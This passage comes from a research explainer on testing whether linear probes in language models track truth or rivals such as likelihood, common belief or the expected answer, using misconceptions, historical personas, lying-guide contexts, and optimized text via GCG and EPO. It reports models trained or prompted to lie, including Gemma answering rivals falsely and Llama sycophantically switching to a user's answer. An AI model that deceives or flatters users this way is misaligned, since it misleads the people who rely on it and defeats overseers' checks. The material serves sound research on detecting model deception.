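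Negated sentences separated truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country that LLaMA-2-70B considers most probable is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and log probability was −0.63 for negated sentences about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. The likelihood probes did well on the affirmative translations, where likely sentences are usually true, but did worse than chance on some datasets where likely sentences are usually false. Probes fitted on true and false statements generalized much better, which is good evidence that they detected more than likelihood.

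But if a candidate gets these negated sentences backwards, it could be tracking either likelihood or the polarity-sensitive direction. Affirmative sentences in which truth and likelihood differ would separate the two explanations. "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-three" is true, yet its last word is fairly improbable because dozens of other numbers would also fit. "The Spanish word 'éxito' means 'exit'" is false (it means "success"), but the resemblance between the words may make the sentence likely. A model's own probabilities will show which of these examples work, without any labels.

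Marks and Tegmark also ran an experiment on test statements that do not separate truth from likelihood. They added probe directions to a model's activations while it judged Spanish translations, and measured how far this made the model treat false statements as true. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction computed from the affirmative sentences about cities scored 0.77. One computed the same way from the likelihood data scored 0.70, even though it was a poor classifier of truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because the translations were affirmative sentences, for which truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95. Repeating the experiment on statements that are likely but false, or unlikely but true, would show whether the likelihood direction really affects the model's judgments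 of truth.

### Misconceptions and the TruthfulQA benchmark

To separate truth from common belief, a pool needs statements that many people get wrong. The best-known source is *TruthfulQA* (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories. Each question has true answers, false answers and a supporting source such as a Wikipedia page. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tested them on a target model. They used what they learned to write 380 more that they expected both people and models to get wrong.

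The target model was the largest version of GPT-3, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Larger models at the time gave more false answers than smaller ones, both in the GPT-3 family and in several others, as one would expect if the models were imitating human errors. However, Lin and colleagues warned that the target model might have answered some questions wrongly for other reasons, such as unusual syntax. Probes might disagree on those questions for reasons unrelated to common belief.

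The wording of the answers is a bigger problem. The original multiple-choice version allowed a test-taker to find the correct answer by picking the odd one out, so in 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested whether the wording still gave the answers away. They used all 790 pairs in the new version and described each answer by six features:

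- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how much it hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

A logistic regression given only these features, without the questions, classified 68.9% of the answers correctly. Without the number of negations as a feature, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a small language model, fine-tuned to choose between the answers without being given the question, reached 83% accuracy.

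Correct answers probably contain "no" or "not" more often because the right response to a popular myth is often to deny it. A probe may therefore be detecting whether an answer is worded like a correction instead of whether it is true, and this rival does well on TruthfulQA. A count of surface features reaches 69% accuracy on these pairs, so 69% is a more informative baseline for a truth probe than the 50% expected from guessing.

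Namjoo and colleagues also developed a program to clean the data. It repeatedly removes the pair of answers whose differences in wording most strongly match the overall pattern, refitting the classifier each time, until the classifier's AUROC falls to a chosen limit. It then restores any removed pairs that do not push the AUROC back over the limit. This left 476 pairs, on which the six features had an AUROC of 0.528, down from 0.715 before cleaning.

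A researcher can check the results of mining by training a classifier on the same six features to predict which statements in the pool the candidates disagree on. This needs no labels, because the candidates' scores already show where they disagree. If the classifier does well, the candidates may differ in how they respond to wording. The next step is then to rewrite some of the statements in a different style and score them again.

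### Statements that people in the past believed

Misconceptions cover only one of the two ways belief and truth can differ, because people also reject true statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, uses both kinds of statement to examine whether a model's internal representation of truth changes when it plays a historical character. Its 15 personas are ten real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona has 120 statements in each of eight categories. The table gives an example of each category for Darwin in 1882. The sentence about the aether comes from the paper, and the others are illustrations.

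| Category | True today? | Accepted by the persona? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | Species change through natural selection. |
| Era-believed | No | Yes | The luminiferous aether transmits light waves. |
| Era-disbelieved | Yes | No | The continents have drifted thousands of kilometers. |
| Era-false | No | No | Earthworms have backbones. |
| Modern-true | Yes | No, or unknown to them | DNA carries genetic information. |
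| Modern-false | No | No, or unknown to them | Apollo 11 landed on Mars. |
| Time-independent | Yes | Yes | Ice is frozen water. |
| Egregiously false | No | No | Fire is colder than ice. |

The time-independent and egregiously false statements are controls that all the personas share. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the statements under rules that required fewer than 30 words and banned hedging and phrases such as "scientists agree that". These rules remove some of the wording cues that affect TruthfulQA. The era-believed and era-false statements also cover the same topics.

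Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from the datasets of Marks and Tegmark, and applied it to Llama 3.3 70B. When the model was not playing a character, era-true statements scored +0.41 on average, era-believed statements −1.10 and era-false statements −0.97. The era-believed statements therefore scored slightly below falsehoods that nobody in the period would have accepted, whereas a probe for what people believed at the time should have scored them close to the era-true ones. Individual era-believed statements may still have scored as true despite the low average, and mining would pick those out.

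A second probe, fitted to tell era-believed from era-false statements, was 95.2% accurate. The model therefore represents some difference between the two categories, but that difference may not be whether people once believed the statements. Era-believed statements describe theories that appear in many books, while many era-false statements were made up and appear in none. A probe that detects familiar claims could separate the two categories just as well.

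The era-disbelieved category is especially useful in a search for probes that track past belief. The correct verdict on era-believed statements is "false", so a probe could get them right just by giving low scores to old-fashioned wording, such as "luminiferous". That doesn't help on era-disbelieved statements, where the correct verdict is "true" and a probe for past belief should answer "false". A candidate probe that gets both categories right can't be relying on a bias towards one answer. Era-disbelieved statements are also easy to label because they are established facts today.

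The truth probe scored era-disbelieved statements only a little lower than era-true ones. The average gap was 0.24, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the gap was positive for nine of the 15 personas. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between era-believed and era-false statements, because Sturgeon and colleagues could not match the topics of the two true categories.

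Sturgeon and colleagues used a method called Open Character Training to give the model a persona's worldview, then compared the original truth probe with one refitted on the retrained model. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The refitted probe scored era-disbelieved statements lower than before, by 0.15 relative to era-true ones, but the original probe's scores did not confirm this drop. A shift of 0.15 is too small to reverse most verdicts, but researchers could look among these statements for firm disagreements. Because the statements are true, labels would favor whichever probe still scored them as true, even if the other probe more accurately reflected what the retrained model had come to represent as true.

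Statements from past eras don't separate truth from what people believe now. Hardly anyone today believes in the luminiferous aether, and most people accept that continents drift, so a probe for present-day belief would agree with a truth probe on both. Detecting such a probe requires the same design with the present-day public in place of the persona. "Male platypuses are venomous" would be a good example of a true statement that many people would reject. TruthfulQA concentrates on popular errors, so a pool needs another source for surprising truths. The surrounding text can also set belief against truth, for instance by having a character speak, and a language model can write new statements as needed.

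### Misconceptions that are famous for being wrong

Common misconceptions may fail to separate a truth probe from a probe for "widely believed". Many articles mention the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon to say that it is false, so a model trained on them may represent the claim as a well-known myth. The claim scored 0.93 on the "widely believed" probe in the invented example earlier, but a real probe might score it 0.2 and so agree with a truth probe.

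In mining, this contamination mainly reduces the number of disagreement cases, because statements on which the candidates agree drop out at step 3. It is more misleading when a researcher has a single probe and treats a good score on misconceptions as proof that it reads truth. Suppose a truth-tracking probe gets 95% of misconceptions right. If a belief-tracking probe would get only 5% right, each correct answer multiplies the odds that the researcher's probe tracks truth rather than belief by 0.95/0.05 = 19. But if debunking articles have raised the belief-tracking probe's score to 80%, each correct answer multiplies those odds by only 0.95/0.80 = 1.19. It would then take about 17 correct answers to provide as much evidence as one did before, even if the errors were independent.

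TruthfulQA is particularly exposed because its questions and answers have been public since 2021. Era-believed statements have the same problem. Sturgeon and colleagues' instructions for writing them give phlogiston, the aether and miasma as examples, all textbook cases of abandoned theories. That may be why era-believed statements scored slightly lower than era-false ones, since a probe that had learned to recognize famous mistakes would produce the same ordering.

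A researcher can measure the contamination by deliberately fitting a probe for common belief. This requires survey data on how many people accept each of a varied set of statements, including obscure errors and surprising truths. The researcher fits the probe to the survey answers, leaving out the famous misconceptions, then uses it to score them. If the probe scores the Great Wall statement as "not believed" when surveys show that most people believe it, the statement is a poor test for separating truth from common belief. Errors that surveys have found but popular articles have not yet debunked should work better, and the survey data shows likely candidates.

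## Which contexts set truth against the expected answer?

Most rival probes agree on a plain statement like "Paris is in France", but they can disagree when it follows a line introducing a guide who always lies. A model's activations at the end of a sentence depend on all the text before it, so the same sentence produces different activations in different contexts. The lying guide reverses what a reader expects but doesn't change whether Paris is in France. A truth probe should therefore give the sentence the same score with or without the guide, while a probe for the expected answer should reverse its score.

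Contexts like this also require almost no labeling work. A researcher takes statements already known to be true or false and places each one in two contexts, one where true answers are expected and one where false answers are expected. Each statement keeps its truth label, and that label and the context together determine whether it is the expected answer.

| Context | Statement | True? | Expected here? |
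|---|---|---|---|
| An honest guide speaks | Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| An honest guide speaks | Paris is in Italy. | No | No |
| A guide who always lies speaks | Paris is in France. | Yes | No |
| A guide who always lies speaks | Paris is in Italy. | No | Yes |

An honest guide's lines can't separate the two features, because the statements we expect from the guide are also the true ones. We expect false statements from a consistent liar, so a truth probe and an expectation probe should disagree on every line the liar speaks. Attributing a thousand labeled statements to the liar gives a thousand such texts without any new fact-checking.

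The expected answer may differ from the answer the model gives. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on the same statements under honest, neutral and dishonest instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of plain affirmative statements correctly when told to be honest and 10% when told to be dishonest and answer incorrectly. Mistral-7B still judged 92% correctly under the dishonest instruction. Under that instruction, a probe for Mistral's output would therefore mostly agree with a truth probe, and a probe for the instructed answer would disagree with both. Researchers need to record both the expected answer and the model's answer.

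Long and colleagues could predict a model's "True" or "False" answer from its activations under all three instructions, and took this as a sign that the model retains factual information when told to lie. But they fitted a separate probe for each instruction, so their result does not show whether any single probe gives the same answer or the opposite one when the instruction changes.

### Alice and Bob

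Several earlier experiments used invented characters to build the conflict into the model or the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 12 + 13 = 35 true and 12 + 13 = 25 false.

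Mallen and colleagues pointed out that a probe fitted on Alice's prompts could be following either the correct answer or the model's next output, because the two are the same there. They tested such probes on Bob's prompts, using the questions on which the two characters disagree. An AUROC of 1 on those questions would mean that the probe follows the correct answer, and 0 would mean that it follows Bob's answer.

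Most probes from the middle layers matched the correct answer, but those from later layers sometimes matched Bob's answer. The best method closed 89% of the AUROC gap between a probe trained to predict Bob's answers (0%) and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts (100%). When it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones, it closed 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79.

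Two probes fitted on the same Alice prompts, one from a middle layer and one from a late layer, are therefore a promising pair of rivals. Mallen and colleagues also proposed a way to choose a layer without labels from Bob's prompts, which is to take the earliest layer where a probe's AUROC on familiar data gets at least 95% of the way from chance to the best layer's value. The rule works because later layers tended to be less reliable in these models, which might not be true of others.

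Four of the datasets use questions like "Does Bob think that this city is the capital?", which is a problem for labels assigned by construction. The literal answer is whatever Bob thinks, so the label that the researchers treat as untruthful is arguably correct. The addition prompts avoid this problem because they present a sum and then name the character who answers.

Farquhar and colleagues put the rival feature into the text without changing the model's weights. Besides the experiment in which Alice misclassifies companies, they ran one in which she has explicit opinions about film reviews. Each prompt contained a review and a line saying that Alice thought it was positive or negative. Her opinion was chosen at random, so a probe that tracked it would classify the reviews no better than chance. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify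 the reviews.

The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so agreeing with her was arguably the expected answer. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. Each text used "positive" or "negative" once for Alice's opinion and once for the answer, and the probe may have detected only whether the two words matched. A simple test would be to have Alice "love" or "hate" the film instead. In another of their experiments, the added words were "Banana" and "Shed", which express no opinion, and many CCS probes learned to tell them apart perfectly. Two probes can therefore disagree on a constructed context because of wording unrelated to the expected answer.

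### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu's game with a secret bit controls for the wording of the answer. Each trial opens with an instruction to the model that an access flag is set to 0 or 1. A user then introduces himself as an ally or a rival, asks for the value and supplies a code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model answers with a single letter. The letters change on every trial, so no letter is tied to truth. With the flag at 1 and that code, the labels are:

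| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

On ally trials, the true bit always matches the prescribed answer, so fitting a probe to either label produces the same probe. No test on ally trials can show which of the two labels that probe tracks.

On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, and reversing every label turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a:

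AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

On rival trials the true answer and the prescribed answer are opposite, so a probe that scores 0.006 for truth scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth, when the probe was tracking the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered every rival falsely. The main result is that final-layer probes fitted only on ally trials averaged 0.006 across three training runs, ranking almost everything backwards. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs, so the true bit could still be read from the same activations.

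As with the quirky models, the results depended on the layer. The ally-only probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers but reversed at later ones. At the final layer, the mixed probe was not just the ally-only probe reversed, because a reversed probe would get the ally trials wrong.

Ally-only probes did not always fail on rivals. A Llama and a Mistral model learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false. The ally-only probes for these models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The two labels are identical on ally trials, so the data cannot distinguish the two readings, but this does not predict which reading a fitted probe will match. Researchers should also check the rate of lying separately for each value of the bit, because an overall rate near 50% can come from a model that lies at random or from one that ignores the question.

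In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, with no extra training, 15 differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals, and compared two ways of testing probes across them. Probes fitted separately on the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe fitted on a reference wording and applied unchanged to the other 14 had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. The two Llama probes mentioned earlier, both perfect on ally trials, were tested on the same wording. The newly fitted probe scored 0.080 on its rival trials, and the reference probe scored 0.986.

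The refitted probes' scores ranged widely, but a researcher who refits her candidates in every context cannot tell whether a change in score comes from the model or from the fit. She should fix the candidates before changing the context. However, a fixed probe may do badly in a new context. On one Gemma model, a mixed probe fell to 0.282 when carried over unchanged to a harder version of the game, although a refitted one reached 1.000.

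The mixed probes had about 700 training examples and the ally-only probes about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so some of the difference between 0.006 and 1.000 may come from the larger training set. More ally trials alone would probably not have fixed the ally-only probe, since each would have had the same ambiguity, but the size of the gain from adding rival trials is uncertain. Mixed fitting also needs rival trials with correct labels, which are easy to get in a game, but nobody would have them for a real model whose lies had gone unnoticed.

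The most serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that finds it may be reading a stored copy of the input, which is much easier than detecting truth. Jayabahu therefore wrote a version in which the model has to work out the bit from two queue lengths and a rule for comparing them. Mixed probes on Gemma could read the stated bit by layer 4, but on the inferred bit they stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, as one would expect if the model first had to compute the answer. However, none of the models tested on this version lied to rivals reliably, and three attempts to train one to do so failed. The near-perfect reversal has so far appeared only in a one-letter game with the answer in the prompt.

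### Users who are wrong and speakers told to lie

Ying and colleagues used contexts closer to ordinary conversation. Their probes for the five kinds of truth worked on each other's data and on some existing tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal, such as concealing insider trading. The probes failed on two datasets in which the truth conflicts with what a user wants.

The first dataset covers sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user against its own answer. Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding an introduction in which an invented expert, such as a data scientist with a mathematics PhD, named a preferred answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. The researchers paired each of these cases with one in which the same expert endorsed the model's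 original answer.

In both halves of a pair, the model's final reply agrees with the user. A probe for "is what the user expects" would therefore score the halves alike, giving an AUROC of 0.5, while a probe for the model's original answer would separate them. The probes scored about 0.55, so they look much more like probes for what the user expects. They might also have failed because the questions were harder than the simple facts used for training, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason. When Ying and colleagues fitted probes on everything but ethics, the AUROC on sycophancy was 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, which has only been trained to predict text, and 0.62 in the chat version. Training a model as an assistant seems to make it represent these two kinds of truth less similarly.

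The labels in this dataset record the model's earlier answer, which can be wrong. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the questions the model had originally answered correctly, so the failure also occurs when the label is the true answer.

The second dataset places true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because they violate the instruction. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for the expected answer should have one near 1. The probes fitted on ordinary statements again scored around 0.55, which matches neither feature. They may respond to both, with the two effects roughly canceling out. A probe fitted on the dishonest-speaker data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is worse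 than chance, as expected from the reversed labels.

The probe fitted on all the datasets together roughly matched the best probe for each one, so Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that fitting on a single kind of data fails to find it. However, the labels complicate a search among truth-like features. To score well on the dishonest-speaker data, the joint probe had to classify "Paris is in France" as a lie when the speaker was supposed to say something false. It therefore detects something closer to honesty as the context defines it than to literal truth. A researcher looking for literal truth would have to label those statements by the facts and refit the probe. The original and refitted probes would then be two new candidates that classify the dishonest speaker's statements in opposite ways.

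### Premises that a model may not accept

A context can also contradict a fact without anyone lying. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses texts that each contain a premise followed by a hypothesis. In one example, the premise is "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis is "The children are wet." The text marks the premise as correct or incorrect, and a probe scores the hypothesis.

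When the text marks a premise as incorrect but the model has reason to think it true, there are two ways to judge what follows. One takes the text at its word, so a hypothesis that depended on the premise loses its support. The other uses the model's own view of the premise, so the hypothesis should score the same as if the text had affirmed it. Let p(h) be the score of the hypothesis alone, and let p(h; q⁺) and p(h; q⁻) be its scores after the affirmed and the denied premise. For a premise that supports the hypothesis, the two approaches predict

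text at its word: p(h; q⁻) ≤ p(h)

model's own view: p(h; q⁻) = p(h; q⁺)

The best evidence comes from school science questions, whose answers a model has probably learned in training. Schouten and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe to Llama-2-7B on texts with affirmed premises. Supported hypotheses scored 0.92 on average after an affirmed premise, 0.50 with no premise and 0.60 after a denied one. A probe that relied only on the text would give no more than 0.50 after a denied premise. The actual score of 0.60 is far closer to that than to 0.92, so this probe mostly relied on the text. In a comparison of two versions of OLMo, another open model, the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions showed more of this reliance on the text. A candidate probe that relied on what the model had learned in training would disagree with a text-reliant probe whenever a text denied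 a well-known fact.

In the same experiments, replacing the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence often shifted the scores of probes fitted without premises about as much as the real premise did. For probes fitted on texts with premises, the shift was roughly half as much, which is still a large effect. Any built context therefore needs a control in which the same statement follows irrelevant text of similar length. If two candidate probes also disagree on the control, the lying guide or the denied premise is not the cause of their disagreement.

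### True in the story or true in the world

Fiction makes the correct label unclear. Ying and colleagues' data include "Peter Pan can fly", which they label true because it is true in the book. The statement appears as a reply to a request for a fact, with no story around it. Peter Pan does not exist, so a probe that tracked only real-world facts would have no basis for ranking that sentence above "Peter Pan cannot fly." Probes fitted on empirical facts nevertheless ranked such pairs well. They may track what is true in a famous character's story, which is how most readers would judge these sentences. Or they may respond to familiarity, since "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers" appears in far more texts than the false version with Tony Stark.

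Neither explanation predicts what a probe will do when one of these statements follows a new story that contradicts a fact, such as one that places Paris in Italy.

| Statement after the story | Correct label |
|---|---|
| In the story, Paris is in Italy. | True |
| In the real world, Paris is in Italy. | False |
| Paris is in Italy. | Depends on whether it continues the story |

The third statement shows which reading a candidate matches by default, but labeling the statement cannot show that the candidate is wrong, because two careful people could label it differently and both be right about the question they had in mind.

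Adding "in the real world" makes the label unambiguous, but it also changes the expected answer, because the reader now expects a fact about geography. The statement then no longer separates truth from expectation, though it does separate truth from agreement with the text so far. A probe that tracks such agreement is a simpler rival, and it would also do well on many ordinary documents because most of what they repeat is true.

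Counterfactual suppositions raise the same difficulty. Most people would call "If Paris were in Italy, Parisians would vote in Italian elections" true, even though "Parisians vote in Italian elections" is false. When a text opens with "Suppose that Paris is in Italy" and then makes the second claim on its own, a labeler has to decide whether the supposition still applies. The researcher should settle this in the written instructions before anyone sees the probes' scores. Otherwise she may choose the reading that favors the candidate she already prefers.

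### From a built context to ordinary text

A reversal in a built context is strong evidence that a probe does not track truth everywhere. The truth label is certain and the probe assigns high confidence to the wrong answer, so neither a missing fact nor a careless labeler can explain the error. But a probe can fail there and still be accurate on ordinary text. Suppose the expected answer is false for 1% of statements in some collection of documents. A perfect expectation probe would then be 99% accurate on that collection and 0% accurate on the lines of a guide who always lies. The built context makes the difference between the candidates easy to see, but it also makes that difference look a hundred times more common than it is in the collection.

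How much the failure matters depends on what the probe is for. A probe that tracks the expected answer may be good enough for checking encyclopedia entries, but not for checking a model's replies to users, because users often state false beliefs and training a model to please them encourages it to agree.

Success in a built context is weaker evidence, because a narrower feature may explain it. Jayabahu's mixed probe could succeed by reading a bit from the prompt, which wouldn't help with a statement about history. The evidence is stronger when the probe also succeeds in contexts that share nothing with the one used to select it. As a modest example, in the version of the game with the inferred bit, a mixed probe fitted on two of the four prompt templates scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 on. However, all four templates required the same kind of comparison, so a probe that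 passed this test might still fail on a flattering reply or a popular misconception.

It also matters whether researchers changed the model's weights. Fine-tuning taught the quirky models to make Bob's errors, and the feature that tracks those errors may not exist in any model without that training. Farquhar and colleagues and Ying and colleagues got their splits from prompts alone, so the features they found were already in the models they studied. Prompts are better for learning about candidates for an existing model.

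Ordinary text also contains these contexts, in satire, advertisements, debate speeches and articles that quote a claim to refute it. A researcher can test whether the candidates that disagreed in the game also disagree on such passages. The passages are unlabeled, but checking a few dozen statements from them would show whether the candidate that did better in the game also does better on ordinary text.

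## How can text be optimized until two probes disagree?

Mining and built contexts only turn up disagreements that somebody has already written down or thought of. A computer can instead start from any sentence, change it word by word, and keep the changes that push two probes toward opposite answers. The search needs a number to increase. Let s_A(x) and s_B(x) be the calibrated scores that probes A and B give a text x before the sigmoid, so that a positive score means "true" and a negative one means "false". To find a text that A calls true and B calls false, the search maximizes

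min(s_A(x), −s_B(x)) + (λ/n) · log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the text under a language model, n is its number of tokens, and λ sets the weight on fluency. A separate run with A and B swapped searches for texts that B classifies as true and A as false. Both runs are useful because a rival probe, such as one that tracks whether a claim is widely believed, can misclassify popular errors as true or surprising truths as false.

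The minimum determines the margin of a disagreement case. The sigmoid turns a score of 1.39 into 0.8 and −1.39 into 0.2, so any text with a minimum of at least 1.39 is a disagreement case at m = 0.3.

Maximizing the difference s_A − s_B can produce a text on which the probes agree, because one extreme score is enough to make the difference large. If A scores a text 13 and B scores it 1, the difference is 12, although both probes classify the text as true. Scores of 3 and −3 are firm opposite answers, yet their difference is only 6. The minimum of s_A and −s_B ranks the two texts correctly, at −1 and 3. If both probes are linear and read the same layer, the difference is the score of a single probe with weights w_A − w_B, and a high score on that probe doesn't show that the scores from A and B have opposite signs.

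This objective is the true-or-false version of one that Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, designed for image classifiers. For an image that model A should see as a 7 and model B as a 3, they maximized

min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

When the only classes are "true" and "false", this reduces to min{p_A, 1 − p_B}, which ranks texts in the same order as min(s_A, −s_B). In practice they used a smooth approximation, because only the smallest term affects the gradient of an exact minimum. For two probes, the smooth version is

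−log[exp(−s_A) + exp(s_B)]

With s_A = 2 and s_B = −1, this puts 27% of the weight on raising A's score and 73% on lowering B's. If A's score were 13 and B's were 1, nearly all the weight would go to lowering B's.

### More than two candidates

Eight candidates form 28 pairs, which means 56 searches if each pair gets both runs. Golan and colleagues suggest searching only a sample of the pairs when there are many models. A single search can also aim for an even split of the whole list. Sort the eight scores from highest to lowest, and maximize

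min(s₍₄₎, −s₍₅₎)

where s₍₄₎ is the fourth-highest score and s₍₅₎ the fifth-highest. The result is positive only when four probes call the text true and four call it false. There are 70 ways to divide the candidates like this, and the search is free to move toward whichever is easiest to reach. Once the text has a label, the next search starts with the four candidates that remain.

Some combinations of answers are impossible. Suppose A, B and C are linear probes with no bias term, and the weights of C are the sum of the weights of A and B. The score of C is then always the sum of the other two scores, so no text can make A and B answer "true" and C answer "false".

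### Why the search needs no labels

The objective contains only the probes' scores and the text's fluency, so a computer can evaluate millions of texts without anyone labeling them true or false. Trying to fool a single probe, by contrast, requires knowing the right answer after every edit. Even a small edit can change that answer, since changing one word of "Paris is in France" can make it false. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers usually avoid this problem by assuming that a change too small to see leaves the right answer unchanged.

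With two probes, it doesn't matter whether an edit changes the right answer. A statement can't be both true and false, so if the probes give opposite answers, at least one is wrong. The researcher needs only one label at the end to find out which, so she can have someone check it carefully.

The search can find no disagreement, for example if two probes give the same answer to every text. It also doesn't target errors that the probes share.

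### Images and sentences that split existing models

Golan and colleagues used their objective to find out which image classifiers respond most like people. They took nine models that recognize handwritten digits and, for each of the 36 pairs, started from random noise and changed the pixels until the two models classified the image as different digits with high confidence. Thirty people then looked at 720 of these images, mixed with 100 ordinary ones, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit.

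A generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like, best predicted the ratings. Most of the others were discriminative models, which learn only to assign labels. When two ordinary discriminative models disagreed about a synthesized image, people usually saw no digit in it, which counted against both models. People usually agreed with the best generative model when it and a discriminative model detected different digits. The generative model kept its advantage when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

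A second experiment used seven models that classify small color photographs, with 60 participants in two groups. A hybrid of the generative and discriminative approaches predicted the participants' ratings best. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants' ratings did.

The models that did best on the synthesized images did not do best on ordinary ones. The discriminative models predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits better than the best generative model did, and a discriminative model did best on ordinary photographs. Synthesized cases can therefore reverse a ranking based on natural ones.

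Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) later applied the idea to language in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They compared nine models' predictions of which of two sentences is more likely to occur. The models ranged from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2. They began with natural eight-word sentences and replaced one word at a time. Each replacement had to lower the sentence's probability under one model while keeping its probability under a second model at least as high as the original sentence's. They then swapped the two models' roles and started again from the same original sentence.

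For example, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which GPT-2 rated much less probable than the original but a model called ELECTRA did not. The same original also became "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which ELECTRA rated much less probable but GPT-2 did not. The two models therefore rank the new sentences in opposite orders.

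One hundred native English speakers chose the sentence in each pair that they would be more likely to come across. The nine models predicted these choices about equally well on random pairs of natural sentences. Many differences between models were significant on natural pairs chosen because two models disagreed about them, and the differences were larger on the synthesized pairs, where the weakest models' accuracy fell far below 50%. GPT-2 did best overall, but the search found errors in it too. People tended to prefer the original sentence to its edited version even when GPT-2 rated the edited version at least as probable.

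The participants agreed with each other more often about synthesized pairs than about natural ones chosen for disagreement. At least nine out of ten made the same choice on 60.0% of the synthesized pairs and 36.6% of the natural ones. They were judging how natural the sentences were, so the same may not hold for truth, but the result shows that an optimized case can be easier to label than a mined one.

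The sentence experiment also suggests starting from a fact that both truth probes classify as true, then editing the text to lower B's score while requiring A's to stay at or above its starting value. Using the minimum instead would allow A's confidence to fall as long as B's answer became firmer.

### One step of the search

A text search has to jump from one token to another, so it can't follow the gradient in small steps the way an image search can by slightly changing a pixel's brightness. For the models that needed the least compute, Golan and colleagues tried all 29,157 words in their vocabulary at the chosen position. Trying every word is too slow for a large model, so most newer methods use gradients to decide which words to try.

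A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table. This is equivalent to multiplying the table by a list that has a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. The lookup has no gradient, but the multiplication does. Let g_i(v) be the gradient of the objective for token v at position i. The estimated effect of replacing token u with v at that position is

g_i(v) − g_i(u)

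Working backward through the model once gives this estimate for every token at every position. For a text of 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 600,000 possible replacements. A method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, uses the estimates as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every token at every position of the current text.
2. Shortlist the tokens with the best estimates at each position, for example the top 512.
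3. Create a few dozen new texts, each with one token replaced by a token from the shortlist.
4. Run each new text through the model to get its exact value, keep the best one and repeat.

The exact evaluation in step 4 is essential because the estimates are poor. They are poor because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) measured how well the estimates picked out good replacements. Among shortlisted replacements that improved a text, those with high estimates were barely more common than those with low ones. But the highest-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, so the gradient still helps find the occasional large gain.

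### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Unconstrained GCG usually produces gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) addressed this in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* with Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which adds a penalty for improbable text to any internal score that has a gradient. The score could be a neuron's activation, a direction in activation space or the minimum for two probes. The penalty is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens, which is the same as the fluency term in the objective above.

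The right weight λ varies from one target to another, so EPO uses eight weights between 0.1 and 10 at once. In each round it makes 32 edited copies of each of its eight texts and then, for each weight, keeps the best of the 256 copies. Every 30 rounds it restarts from just one of its texts to avoid getting stuck. A full run of 300 rounds on Pythia-12B, an open model, took about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

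The search produces a frontier, a set of texts in which none beats another on both score and fluency. In one run, the score was how much more strongly the model predicted "dog" as the next word than the most likely other word, and the search could not use "dog" in the text. Four texts from the frontier follow, with fluency given as perplexity (e raised to the cross-entropy), where lower values mean more fluent text.

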